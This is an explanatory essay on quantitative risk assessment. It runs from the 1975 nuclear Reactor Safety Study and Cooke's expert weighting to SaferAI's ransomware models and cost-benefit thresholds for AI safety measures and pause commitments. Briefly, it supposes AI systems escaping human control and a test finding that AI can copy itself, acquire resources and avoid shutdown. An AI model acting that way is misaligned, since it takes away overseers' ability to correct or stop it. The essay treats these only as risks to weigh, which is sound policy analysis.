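By 1975 American commercial nuclear plants had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for a year is one reactor-year) without a core melting. This was weak evidence that the plants were safe, because if the true rate had been one meltdown in every 100 reactor-years, there would still have been a 13% chance of seeing none in 200.

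To get a better estimate, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on a team led by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, which spent three years and about $4 million breaking hypothetical accidents down into individual failures. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes the two kinds of diagram the team used. An *event tree* starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A *fault tree* works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken valves and operator errors that could cause it. These diagrams let the team use data on parts such as valves and pumps to estimate the probability of a meltdown, which nobody had data on.

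Suppose a reactor pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the core melts only if both emergency pumps then fail. If each pump fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail one time in 100, and a meltdown happens once in 100,000 years. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single maintenance error has disabled both pumps, a meltdown becomes about six times as likely. Engineers call this a *common cause failure*, and it is easy to overlook.

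Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of all the paths to a core melt they had found and got a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which they thought might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They also told the public in their summary that 100 plants were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite was.

Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much, or whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The original team had probably allowed too little for common cause failures, but had also given no credit for operators who improvise in an emergency, as staff at the Browns Ferry plant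 had done. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outsiders couldn't check them properly.

The worst fault was in the presentation. According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team gave the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". The NRC disavowed the summary and announced that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, as the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE points out.

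Yet Lewis and his colleagues called the method itself sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, though one of them doubted it could ever prove that meltdowns are very rare. They advised analysts with poor data to map the paths to an accident, set bounds if they could, and otherwise admit what they didn't know.

Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. In March 1979 failures of this kind, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes, led to the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the study's central figure implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown by that date, and its upper figure about 10%. One accident can't establish a rate, but it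 fits the criticism that the study's error bands were too narrow.

Defenders of the study disagreed about the size of that error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by an industry contractor, argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites another industry report, which found the bounds "perhaps understated" but not necessarily by much.

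### Testing the experts

When analysts have no data for a step, they ask experts, who often disagree. A simple average of the experts' answers gives an overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. From the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that many risk analysts now use. They test the experts with questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't, then weight each expert's opinion by how well that expert did.

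For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 2 of 20 true answers will fall outside her ranges. Cooke's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as she did. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true answers with very wide ones. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is too poor.

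Suppose an expert answers 20 questions, and one true answer falls below her ranges, one falls above, and nine fall inside them on each side of her middle values. This is exactly the spread she should get, so her calibration score is 1. A second expert has four true answers below her ranges, four above, and six inside them on each side of her middle values, so her score is about 0.006. Even if the second expert's ranges are narrow enough to give her twice the first expert's informativeness score, the first expert still gets more than 80 times as much weight.

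Cooke's method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Such questions are feasible when the real question is how often hackers get past a certain kind of defence. They are much harder to find for human extinction, since accuracy on the early questions of the 2022 forecasting tournament had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Cooke's weights are therefore more useful for estimating the steps of an AI accident than its overall probability.

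### A ransomware attack in four numbers

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has tried to do for AI what Rasmussen's team did for reactors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. The one they describe most fully concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, they estimate the yearly damage from four numbers:

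| Factor | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Each step has its own range |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery alone |

Multiplying the most likely values gives $102 million a year. The 6.4% is itself the product of nine probabilities, including a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious software once inside, and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines.

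The researchers then asked how AI would change each number. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. Because this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, the researchers also had a language model play five imaginary experts. The imaginary experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 would bring yearly damage to between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the imaginary experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

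Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and some of their choices show why. For example, they got one figure of 350 attempts per gang a year by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. With their own rate of 6.4%, the same successes would imply about 550 attempts. They also gave every expert equal weight, although some gave much wider ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. Cooke's test questions might have helped them weight the experts.

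In two of the nine scenarios, current AI even appears to reduce the damage. The researchers attribute this partly to the imaginary experts' view that clumsy AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to a statistical artefact. The estimates without AI included a small chance of very large numbers, which raised their average. The imaginary experts often gave narrower ranges, so the average fell.

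*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's plainer account of the project, adds that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. The models also rest on the assumptions that defences never improve and that the factors are independent. A commenter objected that if attacks became very profitable, more gangs would join in and victims would spend more on defence. He suggested describing the AI system to experts and asking them to estimate the total damage instead. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total wouldn't show which step to defend. The team hopes to check its detailed estimates against direct ones.

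A model of ransomware risk can draw on decades of police and company records, but a model of AI systems escaping human control has no comparable data. SaferAI is extending its method to biological and other weapons, but for loss of control a member of the team describes a "very different approach" that relies less on numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on which method is best, although the European Union's code of practice tells AI developers to use "state of the art" methods. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that people use for almost anything.

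### When the disagreement matters

A decision-maker often doesn't need an exact probability. A measure pays for itself if

probability of the catastrophe × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the measure.

Suppose a programme of safety research and inspections costs $50 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above $50 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 10%), or 0.5%. If one adviser estimates the probability at 1% and another at 10%, the expected benefit is $100 billion or $1 trillion, and both should support the programme. If they estimate 0.1% and 1%, the expected benefit is $10 billion or $100 billion, and the decision depends on whose estimate is used.

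The threshold depends just as much on how well the measure works:

| Share of the risk removed | Probability above which the programme pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

This share is hard to estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on the effectiveness of safety controls for the most advanced AI as "severely limited". People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about the programme.

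The decision also depends on the size of the loss. For a loss of $100 trillion, the programme is worth $2 trillion at a probability of 20%, the worried group's final median in the 2023 debate, but only $12 billion at 0.12%, the sceptics' median. If the catastrophe killed 800 million people, a $100 trillion loss would value each life at $125,000. At $625,000 a life, still far below the figures American regulators use, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which is below the sceptics' median, so the median sceptic should support the programme too.

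The rule can also be used to calculate what better information is worth. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right should use the average, 0.55%, which gives the programme an expected net gain of $5 billion. If she could first learn which figure was right, she would spend the money only if it was 1%, and her expected gain would be $25 billion. She should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, $20 billion, to find out, provided that waiting doesn't add to the danger.

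### Can the rule justify anything?

Someone might claim that a new games console has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing human extinction, and value humanity's entire future at a million trillion trillion dollars. The expected loss is then a billion billion dollars, so following the rule leads to the clearly wrong conclusion that the console should be banned at almost any price.

One answer is that equally tiny probabilities exist on the other side. The console might inspire a child who later saves humanity, and without evidence for either story there is no reason to act on one rather than the other. Another answer is to cap the loss, as the $100 trillion example does. But most estimates in the AI dispute aren't nearly this small. The sceptics' 0.12%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 64,000 a year. The NRC study put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 30,000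 for drowning and 1 in 100,000 for air travel, and governments spend money to prevent deaths from both. The objection is much stronger against anyone who accepts a probability of one in a billion and still demands drastic action because the stakes are high.

Measures can also add risk. A pause in one country might let a less careful rival take the lead, and a licensing system might concentrate power in a few companies. If a measure has a 60% chance of removing 20% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 15%, it removes 6% of the risk on average, and the threshold for the $50 billion programme rises from 0.5% to 0.83%. If the chances were reversed, the measure would add risk on average, and no probability of catastrophe could justify it.

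Delaying or forgoing AI also means losing its benefits. Growiec and Prettner modelled a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In their baseline, the planner spends heavily to reduce the risk, and may refuse to develop transformative AI if some of the risk can't be removed. If extra wealth can keep making people better off without limit, the planner may accept the remaining risk, because great wealth can then outweigh a chance of extinction. The planner still spends heavily on safety in that case. The case for spending on safety is therefore more robust than the case for giving up AI, which depends on a contestable assumption about how much extra wealth can improve people's lives.

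### False alarms and missed dangers

In February 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The US government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all. Officials stopped the campaign that December, and the episode damaged public trust in vaccination.

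Preparing for a pandemic was reasonable, because making a vaccine takes months. But the government made a serious mistake when it treated producing the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. It could have stockpiled doses and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone, as some scientists recommended.

The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent more than $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the warnings had prevented serious failures, while others thought the warnings had been nonsense.

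The quiet new year was only weak evidence about whether the danger had been real. If it had a 90% chance of happening given a real danger and good repairs, and a 99% chance given an exaggerated danger, the likelihood ratio in favor of exaggeration is only 1.1. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But they may have relied less on old computers, and they benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone. The best evidence came from tests before the deadline, in which engineers set computer clocks forward and watched unrepaired programs fail. AI developers who want credit for preventing a disaster will need similar records of what their models do without the safeguards.

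Even a sensible policy produces many apparent false alarms. If there were 1,000 separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, ten disasters would happen on average. Spending $50 billion on each danger to cut its risk by 10% would prevent one of them on average. The measures would cost $50 trillion in total and save $100 trillion, but about 999 of them would prevent nothing. People who see this may stop listening to warnings. If that lost trust adds $30 billion to the cost of each measure, the probability of disaster needed to justify it rises from 0.5% to 0.8%.

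### Precaution, resilience and triggers

The main policy responses to AI risk ask their supporters to believe different things.

| Response | Example | What its supporters have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | A temporary ban on training more capable models | The risk justifies the lost benefits, delay will make AI safer, and rivals will comply |
| Resilience | Better defences for hospitals and power grids | Much of the harm will come in forms that society can resist or recover from |
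| Triggered commitments | A pause if tests find a specified dangerous ability | The evidence will arrive before the disaster, and people will keep their promises |

Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it can be very expensive. If a pause costs $1 trillion and removes 20% of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, it is worth the money only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" would justify the pause, but the 2% that the median superforecaster gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100 wouldn't. Some supporters of precaution avoid this calculation by drawing red lines. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit some risks outright instead of managing them. Supporters of a red line don't need an exact probability, but they still have to believe that it forbids the right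 thing and that inspectors could detect a violation.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because it helps under almost every view of AI. Suppose a $50 billion programme to protect computer networks would prevent $45 billion of ordinary crime. The reduction in catastrophic risk then has to justify only the remaining $5 billion. If the programme removes 10% of that risk, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it falls to 0.05%, so advisers who estimate 0.1% and 1% can both support it. Someone who expects a superintelligence to outwit every defence can support it too, but she will think it removes far less than 10% of the risk and will want further measures.

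Triggered commitments let people with different expectations sign the same agreement. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate thought there was a 1% chance of a finding by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that finding triggered a pause costing $1 trillion, the sceptic would expect the commitment to cost $10 billion, a hundredth of the cost of pausing now. A worried participant would get a pause in many of the cases where she thinks it matters, but not if tests missed the dangerous ability or it appeared too late for anyone to respond.

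Several AI companies already have policies of this kind, but they are easy to weaken. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in its safety policy and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". SaferAI criticises this wording because a company can reinterpret it when it becomes inconvenient. Murray and colleagues add that a policy that measures abilities but not risk can't show whether the required precautions are enough.

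A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret, but it has to allow for uncertainty. The NRC eventually adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would have met it, but the top of his range, 1 in 4,000, would have exceeded it. With a 200-fold range like the one in SaferAI's ransomware model, a company could defend almost any decision by choosing a convenient point in the range. A commitment that uses such estimates should state in advance which point in the range must stay below the limit and who outside the company will calculate it.
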